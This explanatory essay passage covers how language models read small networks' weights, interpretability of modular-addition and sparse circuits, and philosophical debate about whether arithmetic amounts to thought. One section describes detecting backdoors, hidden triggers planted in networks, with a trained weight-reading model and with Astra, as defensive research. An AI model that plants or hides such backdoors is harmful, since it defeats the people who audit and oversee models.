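These are the results for the trained networks, without the reordered copies:

| What Claude had to name | Correct | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Atari game | 14 of 20 | Breakout |
| Control task, first version | 7 of 20 | LunarLander |
| Control task, second version | 6 of 20 | An unrelated benchmark of the same shape |
| Shape that an image generator draws | 9 of 15 | Handwritten digits |
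| Language of the training text | 5 of 15 | English |

Each Atari network takes the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input and scores 18 joystick actions. One byte may hold the position of the ball, but nothing in the network labels it. Claude identified the game in all five attempts for Pong and Freeway, four of five for Breakout, and none for Ms. Pac-Man. It had no list of games to choose from, and random guessing among just these four would be right a quarter of the time.

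Claude usually reached its answer in two steps. The prompt listed the first layer's weights with one line per input, each a column of W, and Claude first looked for lines with unusually large weights. In the Breakout network, the largest were for bytes 99, 109, 70, 101, 105 and 103. Claude then recalled from published maps of Atari memory that byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position and byte 101 its vertical position. Kundu found that the bytes Claude picked almost exactly matched the lines with the largest norms (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and that Claude's labels matched the published maps.

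Kundu calls the first step reading and the second recall. In the Ms. Pac-Man network, Claude managed only the reading. It picked out eight bytes with large weights but recalled no map that matched them, so it guessed games such as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, with low confidence.

The first step still infers importance from weight size. Every byte can range from 0 to 255, which greatly reduces the problem of differing units, but some bytes may hardly change during play. Kundu's check therefore confirms that Claude found the largest weights, not that the network depends most on those bytes.

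### Guessing from the shape

The control tasks were CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and LunarLander. Their different numbers of inputs and actions would have revealed which was which, so Kundu padded them all to 8 inputs and 4 actions, the same numbers LunarLander has. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, counting the reordered copies, so its five correct answers on LunarLander are not evidence that it read the weights. The other two answers were for MountainCar, where it correctly inferred from the very large weights on velocity that velocity has a tiny range.

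CartPole has only two actions, so Kundu had assigned two of the network's four outputs to each. The trained network therefore gave nearly equal scores to the first and third outputs, and likewise to the second and fourth. These pairs were a clue that the network played CartPole. Claude noticed them in every CartPole attempt but mistook them for LunarLander's two side engines.

In the second version, Kundu padded the tasks to 10 inputs and 5 actions. This happened to be the shape of a different benchmark, which Claude named in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, Claude mentioned the padding and answered correctly.

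Padding can be detected from the weights because training normally changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. A padded input is always zero, so its weights keep their random starting values. In one attempt on Acrobot, Claude reasoned that the lists of weights for different inputs would have started out exactly perpendicular, and that those for padded inputs should still be. It counted six inputs whose weights had changed, which matches the number Acrobot has. The weights therefore contained enough information to rule out the wrong answers, but Claude found it only when it reasoned at length. Its correct answers took between 5,600 and 28,800 tokens, compared with about 2,000 for the usual wrong one.

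### Rings, digits and languages

The image generators were diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise from random pixels in several steps. Each had learned to draw filled circles, squares or triangles on a 16-by-16 grid. Kundu's versions predict the clean image directly, so a neuron in the last hidden layer has one outgoing weight for each pixel, and those weights form a small image. Claude treated the output biases as the average image and each neuron's outgoing weights as part of an image.

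This worked for shapes with straight edges, and Claude named squares and triangles in four of five attempts each. With circles, it noticed the curves but described handwritten digits every time, including in the two attempts on reordered copies. One circle answer counted as correct only because the description of a digit 0 contained the word "ring", so 8 of 15 would be a fairer score than 9. Goworek and colleagues report that Claude named the shape in 8 of 9 attempts on the generators from the original post, so the mistake may have been related to Kundu's networks or prompt.

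Kundu also trained three small language models, one each on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, and removed the parts that connect characters to numbers. Claude could do calculations on the remaining matrices but could not run the models. It identified the training data as English all 15 times, even though it had estimated that the Python model used many more distinct characters than the other two, which was a useful clue.

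Yet in all 15 attempts, Claude found the attention head that continues repeated text. This head finds an earlier occurrence of the current character and copies what came next. Claude identified it by multiplying the heads' weight matrices together, much as Elhage and colleagues had done. Every head it named had a higher measured copying score than any it left out. A copying head is easier to find in weights than a language is, because copying depends on how the matrices combine, regardless of which characters they handle.

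### Satellite images and frogs

Ahmed found a similar pattern in image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 received every parameter as text and had no tools. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, it named the dataset with 90% and 92% confidence. It had identified several hidden neurons that push outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 in one direction and the other six in the opposite direction. In CIFAR-10's usual class order, those four outputs correspond to vehicles and the rest to animals.

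Ahmed then reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the split in its new place but still named the outputs in their usual order, so it labeled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

Claude also misread a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It identified the network as a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled one output "frog" partly because a feature it called dark green favoured that output. The feature does respond to green and favour that output, but the output stands for trees.

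Ahmed concludes that the model combines arithmetic at the two ends of the network with knowledge of well-known datasets, and finds no sign that it follows signals through the middle layers. Most conditions had only one run. It may also be unrealistic to expect anyone to trace 125,000 numbers through five layers in a single reply without a calculator.

### Traces of training

Claude was better at working out how a network's training had gone. In Kundu's experiments, it identified all 10 untrained networks. Common software draws a neuron's starting weights from the range ±1/√n, where n is the neuron's number of inputs, and Claude often recognised this range.

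This is a better result than in the tests of sparse autoencoders on random networks, where the scores barely changed, but it relies on knowing the usual starting values. Ahmed also scrambled a trained classifier's weights within each matrix, which destroyed what the network had learned but kept the same set of values. Claude didn't detect the scrambling and guessed CIFAR-10 again, though with only 45% confidence.

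Knowing the range of a network's starting weights can also reveal something about its training data. Ahmed trained some networks on grey images of Japanese characters, copied into the red, green and blue inputs. Because the three copies are identical, training changes their weights by the same amount, so the differences between those weights stay as they were at the start. Each of these weights starts within ±1/√27, or about ±0.192, so two of them can't differ by more than 0.385. The largest differences were 0.367 and 0.345, and Claude correctly concluded that the images were grey. But the test isn't conclusive, because two lightly trained networks for colour photographs of fast food also stayed below the limit, at 0.383 and 0.382.

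Claude then named the dataset as MNIST, the famous collection of handwritten digits, with 80% to 85% confidence.

### The same weights with a different function

Kundu's second control, reordering the hidden neurons, revealed little. Claude named 6 of 8 reordered Atari networks correctly, about the same rate as before. But reordering leaves each input with the same set of weights, so it would hardly affect a model that relies on finding inputs with large weights.

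Kumar and Najan (2026) point out in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* that a language model might recognise a network from superficial regularities, such as the sizes of its weights, without working out what it computes. A change that preserves the network's function doesn't test for this, because the model can ignore the change and still be right. They therefore propose a test that changes the function by connecting the hidden neurons to the output differently, while keeping the same weights in each layer.

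For example, the XOR network from earlier computes h₁ − 2h₂. Swapping its two output weights gives −2h₁ + h₂:

| x₁ | x₂ | Original output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

Both versions have the same set of weights in each layer. A model that relied only on those sets would give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one.

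Kumar and Najan gave language models tiny networks with four inputs, eight hidden neurons and three classes, and asked which class each network would assign to particular inputs. They built the networks so that a shortcut ignoring the exact output connections would be right about 95% of the time. On inputs where the swap changed the answer, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B gave the new answer 90.6% of the time and the old one 1.0% of the time. A second test, with new networks and an additional model, gave similar results.

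Language models can therefore calculate what a tiny network does. But with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen showed no sign of using the weights. It seems to work through the network's calculations in its written reasoning, which becomes impractical for large networks. These tests also supply the inputs, and nobody has shown that a model answering "Which game is this?" does the same kind of calculation.

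Shuffling the weights remains a useful way to check whether a model is guessing. When Goworek and colleagues gave the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro game networks with shuffled weights, it answered "Pac-Man" in 7 of 8 attempts, with a median confidence of 80%.

### Training a model to read weights

General-purpose language models have probably had little training in reading weights. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model specifically to read the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. A learned linear layer converts each row of weights into a form the language model can process, so the model doesn't have to read the numbers as text.

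Kabra and colleagues first trained their language model to predict a transformer's output for a given input. It learned to compute dot products, but its accuracy on a whole MLP plateaued at 45%. A classifier that used only the residual stream from before the MLP also reached 45%. The language model had learned to ignore the MLP's weights. The researchers then had it handle one weight matrix at a time and used ordinary code for the nonlinearities and normalisation. Its accuracy rose to 99% on transformers it had not seen before.

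They also trained a version to answer questions about abnormal weights, such as whether a network has dead neurons, and used its answers to look for *backdoors*. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. The training included harmless abnormalities but no backdoors. Given one network with a backdoor and one without, the model gave the first a higher suspicion score 93% of the time for a simple kind of backdoor, and 81% of the time for a mixture of four kinds. A hand-made statistic did slightly better on the simple kind but was no better than chance on a fainter kind.

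At a setting that caught 94% of the simple backdoors, the model also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If one network in a hundred had such a backdoor, only about 1 in 22 flagged networks would have one. Kabra and colleagues note that the model detects statistical side effects of a backdoor rather than the backdoor itself. Astra has a similar limitation. Goworek and colleagues report that in all 10 runs it picked out a language model that had been given a backdoor during training, but it never found the trigger.

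### What inputs and background knowledge add

Together with the architecture, a network's weights determine its output for every possible input, and a language model can sometimes work out the whole rule from them. Goworek and colleagues tested this on a Breakout network whose weights Astra had written directly, without training. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated the network into a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. A trained Breakout network uses nearly all its weights, and its units don't follow such a tidy plan.

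But the weights don't determine what the inputs and outputs stand for. Byte 99 holds the ball's position because a programmer wrote the game that way, and the same weights could be applied to any other 128 numbers. Claude supplied the missing names from memory, correctly for Breakout and wrongly for the satellite images. Its methods may come from memory too. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra's abilities probably emerged because its training included people's earlier experiments of this kind.

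The weights also don't show which inputs a network usually gets, though running it even a few times can help with that. Kundu gave Claude three pairs of language models. In each pair, one model had learned to repeat a user's suggested answer and the other to answer correctly. Claude picked the right model from the weights alone in all six attempts, while Astra had failed all four times in the original study. Claude had the table that connects tokens to numbers, which may have made the task easier, and used it to find attention heads that copy answer labels such as "A" or "B". But a model that answers correctly also has to output a label, so Claude was only about 72% confident.

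When Claude could also see where the heads attended on a few prompts of its own, its confidence rose to 87%, and it named different heads. On 200 new prompts, those heads attended far more to the user's suggestion in the model that repeated it than in the honest one. The heads Claude had named from weights alone did not pass this test. They may still have been involved, because the test measures attention rather than copying.

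## Has any layer been explained completely?

Researchers have come closest to explaining a whole trained layer in small networks that do simple arithmetic. The best-studied task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. If p is 59, the answer for 40 and 30 is 11.

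There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so anyone can check that the network answers them all correctly, but explaining how it does so is much harder.

### Adding angles

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out most of the method that one such transformer had learned. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle A = 2πka/p, and the network represents it as the point (cos A, sin A). Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network can do by multiplying coordinates:

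cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

A full turn leads back to the same point on the circle, so adding the angles accounts for the remainder. The network then scores each possible answer c, with angle C, as cos(A + B − C), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The network adds up the scores from several circles because some wrong answers score close to 1 on a single circle. At frequency 12, for example, an answer that is off by 5 has an angle off by 60/59 of a turn, so it scores 0.994. If frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 count equally, the correct answer totals 4 and the answer that is off by 5 totals only 0.85.

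Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the MLP, but not how the MLP turns one into the other, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). They studied a slightly different transformer, whose attention layer always gives both numbers equal weight. Its MLP therefore receives the average of the two points, which is

cos((A − B)/2) × (cos S, sin S), where S = (A + B)/2

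The average points in the direction halfway between A and B, so the MLP has to double the angle to get A + B. Zhong and colleagues, who discovered this method in 2023 and called it the "pizza" algorithm, had confirmed the doubling only by running the MLP on every input.

### An MLP that measures an area

Each neuron in this MLP works mainly with one frequency. Its incoming weights give it a preferred angle φ, and its activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(S − φ)). Its outgoing weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(C − 2φ). Yip and colleagues found this doubling of the angle in the trained weights, and found that the preferred angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, about 3 degrees apart for frequency 12.

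The score for c is the sum over all these neurons:

score ≈ Σ w ReLU(cos(S − φ)) cos(C − 2φ)

We can picture each neuron as a thin rectangle, where w is the width and the rest is the height. The sum then approximates the area under a curve, which is the integral of ReLU(cos(S − φ)) cos(C − 2φ) over all angles φ. We can calculate it as follows:

1. Measure each neuron's angle from S by writing φ = S + u. The expression becomes ReLU(cos u) cos(C − 2S − 2u).
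2. ReLU makes this zero unless u is between −90 and 90 degrees. In that range, ReLU(cos u) is just cos u.
3. Rewrite the other cosine as cos(C − 2S) cos 2u + sin(C − 2S) sin 2u. The part with sin 2u cancels out, because its values at u and −u are opposite.
4. This leaves cos(C − 2S) times the area under cos u cos 2u between −90 and 90 degrees, which is 2/3.

Since 2S = A + B, the result is (2/3) cos(A + B − C), the score that the network needs.

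Even twelve neurons give a reasonable approximation. Suppose their angles are 30 degrees apart, and A, B and C are all zero.

| Neuron's angle | Activation | Weight for c | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° and −30° | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.43 each |
| 60° and −60° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 each |
| The other seven | 0 | varies | 0 |

The products add up to 1.37. Each rectangle is π/6 (about 0.52) wide, so the estimated area is 0.72, compared with the exact value of 0.67. The trained MLP has 512 neurons for its four frequencies, and its sums differ from the integral by only 3% to 5%.

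### Explanations as short proofs

Yip and colleagues measured that 3% to 5% by trying every input, which requires no understanding of the MLP. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard, that a good explanation should lead to a short proof that the network performs well. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this standard can grade explanations from any other method.

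Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation on the network's weights, and its length is roughly the number of operations in the calculation. Running the network on every input is a valid proof, but a very long one. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that some cases don't need checking. Wherever the explanation has a gap, the proof has to use the worst case there.

Gross and colleagues tried to explain a layer completely in 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has an attention layer but no MLP. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies the number that gets the most attention.

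| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together, because they get little attention | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The 34-million-operation proof works because attention computes a weighted average. If the network is right when the remaining numbers are all the same, it is also right when they are a mixture. This shortcut makes the proof about 4 million times shorter while lowering the guarantee by less than five percentage points, so the explanation must capture most of the mechanism. The further drop to 70.2% comes from treating approximate patterns as exact and allowing for the worst possible error.

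Two problems prevented shorter and tighter proofs. First, Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to check the copying step without multiplying out its matrices in full. Second, small errors added up. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and a single pattern dominates it, with a singular value of about 7,800 compared with 13 for the next. To use this pattern with less computation, they had to simplify each of the four matrices before multiplying them, then allow for the worst way the leftover errors could combine. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee became useless.

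A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1, but a proof that can't rely on the signs has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. In that case, even a correct explanation might not lead to a short, tight proof.

### What the area explanation guarantees

Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their MLP. The curve's height changes by at most 2 per radian, which limits how wrong each rectangle can be. They added these limits together, plus an allowance for output angles that aren't exactly double, to get a maximum error for all inputs without running the MLP on any of them.

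| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Guaranteed maximum | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

These guarantees are informative, since predicting that the MLP always outputs zero would give an error of 100%. But they are 10 to 16 times the actual errors, partly because errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel in ways that Yip and colleagues couldn't calculate efficiently.

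The guarantees also cover only part of the layer. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the table covers only the |x|/2 part because the x/2 part integrates to zero. For the whole ReLU, the guarantee at frequency 12 is worse than predicting zero. The calculation omits the MLP's biases and some small terms.

The main formula is also inaccurate when A and B are on opposite sides of the circle. Their average is then at the centre, so the formula predicts that all the scores will be close to zero. The trained network mostly avoids this problem. A formula without the shrinking factor |cos((A − B)/2)| explains 98% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 86% for the formula that includes it. Yip and colleagues trace the difference to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one, which raises the correct answer's score when the main frequency fails.

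They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights. In those 100, the area was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The account therefore fits many networks with this design, but not all. Networks that learn modular addition can also use the clock method, the pizza method or more complex procedures, according to the abstract of a paper by Zhong and colleagues.

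### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, asks for a good estimate instead of a proof. ARC thinks an explanation should let someone estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing random inputs.

ARC also has a stricter measure, which counts in bits the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. Checking whether a weight is positive adds one bit to the total, and finding that two numbers match to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to it.

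ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that researchers can use as test cases. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks, which apply the same layer again for each new input. These networks take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

ARC built a perfect version of the network by hand for two numbers. After the network reads x₀ and then x₁, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, and the score for the other position is the second minus the first. For the numbers 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly chooses the first position, which holds the smaller number.

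The trained version has 10 parameters and works in a similar way, but in some cases it weights the two numbers slightly unequally. From the size of this mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation took about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly meets its stricter standard.

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's view |
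|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons compute. One tracks the largest number seen before the latest one. Others compare the latest number with the largest in a group that leaves one number out. Leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, so these comparisons can help find the second-largest number. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match them to a plan. ARC used the leave-one-out idea to build a network by hand with 99% accuracy, but that network has 22 neurons, and most of the trained neurons don't correspond to any of those 22.

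ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as random testing does. One reader, Martin Keane, found that the network is always right if all inputs except the two largest are set to zero, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other eight inputs. Keane also reduced the network to a series of linear steps, but this requires knowing which neurons are active at each step. No one seems to have published a solution yet.

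### Training with fewer connections

Another option is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

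The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted code equally well.

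The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron is active on either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues also examined a circuit that distinguishes nested lists from flat ones. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to fail to close the outer list. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than showing that the circuit reproduces known answers, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a failure they hadn't seen.

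Even so, these explanations cover tasks rather than layers. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit accounts for only nine. The researchers also hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have individual explanations, far more than in ordinary models.

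Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones.

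They therefore also tried training a sparse model to mirror an existing ordinary one, with learned layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

### A calculator in a large model

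The circles from modular addition also appear in large language models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding angles on a circle of 12 months as the researchers had expected.

The model represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. In an example from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, 17 is at position 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle and 7 on the period-10 circle. The large circles narrow down the answer, and the small ones help separate neighbours such as 16 and 17.

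Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP. Different groups of these 28 neurons handle different circles. For questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of them use one of their two rows of incoming weights for the starting point and the other for the amount to add. This may make use of the multiplication in a gated neuron, since adding angles requires multiplying their coordinates.

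Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%. When the researchers copied the internal sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it output 14 or, oddly, 114.

The remaining errors were mostly on sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons for the larger circles. They also didn't study how later layers turn 14 into February. To change the model's answers by moving its state around the circles, they had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their normal size, which is one reason Goodfire calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". The experiments don't show what the 28 neurons do in text unrelated to arithmetic.

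### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The MLP that Yip and colleagues explained has 131,072 weights, about 300 times as many as the whole network that ARC couldn't explain. The MLP is easier to understand because its neurons perform the same operation at different angles, so one formula describes hundreds of them. More neurons can even help, because the MLP approximates an area with rectangles, and the approximation improves as more neurons make the rectangles narrower.

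ARC's 16 neurons don't follow such a regular pattern, and the network applies them ten times in a row, so a small error in approximating one step affects all the later steps. For the two-number network, ARC could check every combination of active and inactive neurons separately, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

A wide network can be easy to analyse even if it hasn't learned anything. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does what its title describes by calculating how the weights transform the whole distribution of inputs. The quirks of individual neurons presumably average out in a wide random layer, but they matter in ARC's small trained networks.

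The kind of task matters as well. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automatically converted recurrent networks into working Python programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks. Their method translates a network's internal states into whole numbers and then into a machine with a finite number of states. The networks in ARC's second-largest task take any real numbers as input, so a finite number of states may not be enough to describe them.

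A network is also easier to explain completely if it makes no mistakes. For modular addition, it is enough to explain why the network always gives the correct answer. To estimate the accuracy of a network that is right 95.3% of the time, an explanation must also account for the 4.7% it gets wrong. Knowing a good way to do the task doesn't help much in explaining those errors, as ARC's more accurate hand-built network shows.

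How hard it is to explain a layer completely depends on what counts as complete. Feucht and colleagues explained what 28 neurons do on a few kinds of question, while ARC wants to calculate a network's accuracy over all its inputs. Nobody has come close to doing that for a layer of Llama. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC argues that most neural networks will be too complex for people to understand fully, so it is looking for explanations that a computer can find and use, even if no person can follow them.

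## Can weighted sums amount to cognition?

Yip and colleagues explained their MLP down to single multiplications without needing to mention thought. Some people conclude from such explanations that a language model is only arithmetic and so can't think, while others reply that a brain is only cells, yet thinks. This argument treats three questions as one: whether a single layer thinks, whether a network of layers does, and whether knowing the arithmetic settles either question.

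Hardly anyone argues that a single layer thinks, even though its outputs don't have to be simple. A wide enough MLP could give the right response to every input. Suppose all inputs are 0 or 1. A ReLU neuron with weights (1, −1, 1) and a bias of −1 outputs 1 for the input (1, 0, 1) and 0 for the other seven. With one such neuron for each possible input, and the right answer stored in each neuron's output weights, one MLP could look up the answer to any question. If the questions were 100 binary digits long, it would need about 10³⁰ neurons.

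In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a system whose programmers had prepared a good answer to anything a judge could ask, so its conversation was indistinguishable from an adult's. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), the consensus among philosophers is that this "Blockhead" would not be intelligent. If that is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, and two networks with identical outputs could differ in whether they are intelligent.

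Millière and Buckner treat lookup as the null hypothesis for language models. The hypothesis is plausible because deep networks can memorise millions of randomly assigned labels. They argue that language models can also blend patterns from their training into new outputs. The 28 neurons in Llama that add numbers, months and hours are a small piece of evidence for this view, because a lookup table would not be expected to use the same entries for calendar calculations and sums.

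### The mill, the room and the gym

In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked readers to imagine a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing against one another and nothing that could explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts, and never to a machine. In a neural network, the visitor would see contributions, sums and ReLUs instead of pushing parts.

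A visitor's failure to notice something is weak evidence that it isn't there. None of the 512 neurons in Yip and colleagues' MLP doubles an angle, but the layer as a whole does, and a visitor could inspect the neurons one at a time without suspecting it. This answers Leibniz well for functions such as adding or recognising, but poorly if having an experience involves something beyond what a system does, which philosophers still disagree about.

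In John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for responding to Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the person answers written questions as well as a native speaker would, but still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing that this person lacks, because both handle symbols according to their shapes, and that can't give the symbols meaning.

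Critics replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work mentally, and still not understand a word. In 1990 he adapted the story to neural networks by replacing the room with a gym full of English speakers, each of whom does the arithmetic of one unit and passes on the result. Paul and Patricia Churchland answered that no neuron in a brain understands English either. The fact that no one in the gym understands Chinese therefore doesn't settle whether the network understands anything.

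Searle later made the more radical claim that computation isn't a physical property. He argued that whether a voltage counts as a 1 depends on who is interpreting it, and that under an inventive enough interpretation, the molecules in a wall are running a word processor. If he's right, a network computes weighted sums only relative to an observer, and those sums can't explain why anything thinks.

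Searle's wall example is a weaker objection than it seems, because the interpreter has to match the wall's molecules to the program after the fact. A chip running the example neuron from earlier sections outputs 1 for the inputs (2, 1, 0.5) and would have output 0 if the third input had been 0.1, but nobody can say what the wall would have output for different inputs. Searle's argument is stronger when applied to meaning, because a network's weights, including those of the Breakout network, don't determine what its inputs stand for.

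### What next-word prediction leaves out

Shanahan (2022) argues more narrowly, in *Talking About Large Language Models*, that a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. A language model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". It predicts likely words in the same way when it supplies "the Shire" as the place Frodo returned to, or "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle". Only people can see that the first answer is a fact about the world, the second a fact about a novel and the third barely a fact at all.

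Shanahan therefore thinks that knowing where Burundi is differs from knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, but it makes no sense to say that they know that twinkle twinkle little.

An obvious reply is that training could have produced something like beliefs, since having them might be the best way to predict text. Shanahan answers that a model on its own can't check its words against anything outside its text, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth, whatever they are. It may encode knowledge without believing any of it, as an encyclopedia does.

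Shanahan's argument depends on how a system is connected to the world, not on layers being arithmetic. He distinguishes the bare model from the larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot, and says that the paper doesn't rule out beliefs for such systems in principle. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), he objects to readers who took the earlier paper as reductionist. Engineers can change a system's connection to the world without changing the layers. For example, a system that writes a program, runs it and compares the result with its own prediction has an external check that a simple question-answering bot lacks. Whether such a check is enough for belief is debatable, and inspecting the weights W won't settle it.

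### Several true descriptions

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that we can describe any information-processing system at three levels. Here they are for Yip and colleagues' MLP:

| Level | Question | Answer for this MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it work out, and what for? | The direction of A + B on a circle, which the network needs in order to find the remainder |
| Algorithmic | How does it represent things, and what steps does it take? | It represents numbers as angles and doubles an angle by approximating an area |
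| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | 512 neurons' weighted sums, which a chip calculates |

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) places claims about what a network computes at the upper two levels. All three descriptions are true, and the lowest is compatible with the other two. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for inferring from a true low-level description that a system lacks some higher-level capacity. An example would be "It only multiplies and adds, so it can't be doubling angles."

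Low-level descriptions can rule out a capacity, though. A single linear layer can't compute XOR. To output 0 when both inputs are off, its bias must be 0. To output 1 when either input is on alone, both weights must be 1. But then it outputs 2 instead of 0 when both are on. This argument rules out XOR because it covers every possible choice of weights. Nobody has a similar proof for understanding or belief, partly because nobody has defined either precisely enough to prove anything about it.

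The Churchlands made the point with an analogy. Someone in 1864 hears James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves and tests it by waving a magnet in a dark room. The room stays dark, so the sceptic concludes that electromagnetic waves can't be light. But the magnet does make electromagnetic waves, which are just far too long to see. If it moves back and forth five times a second, they are about 60,000 kilometres long, while visible waves are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. Similarly, a person slowly shuffling symbols in a room may be too far from a working mind for our intuitions to be useful.

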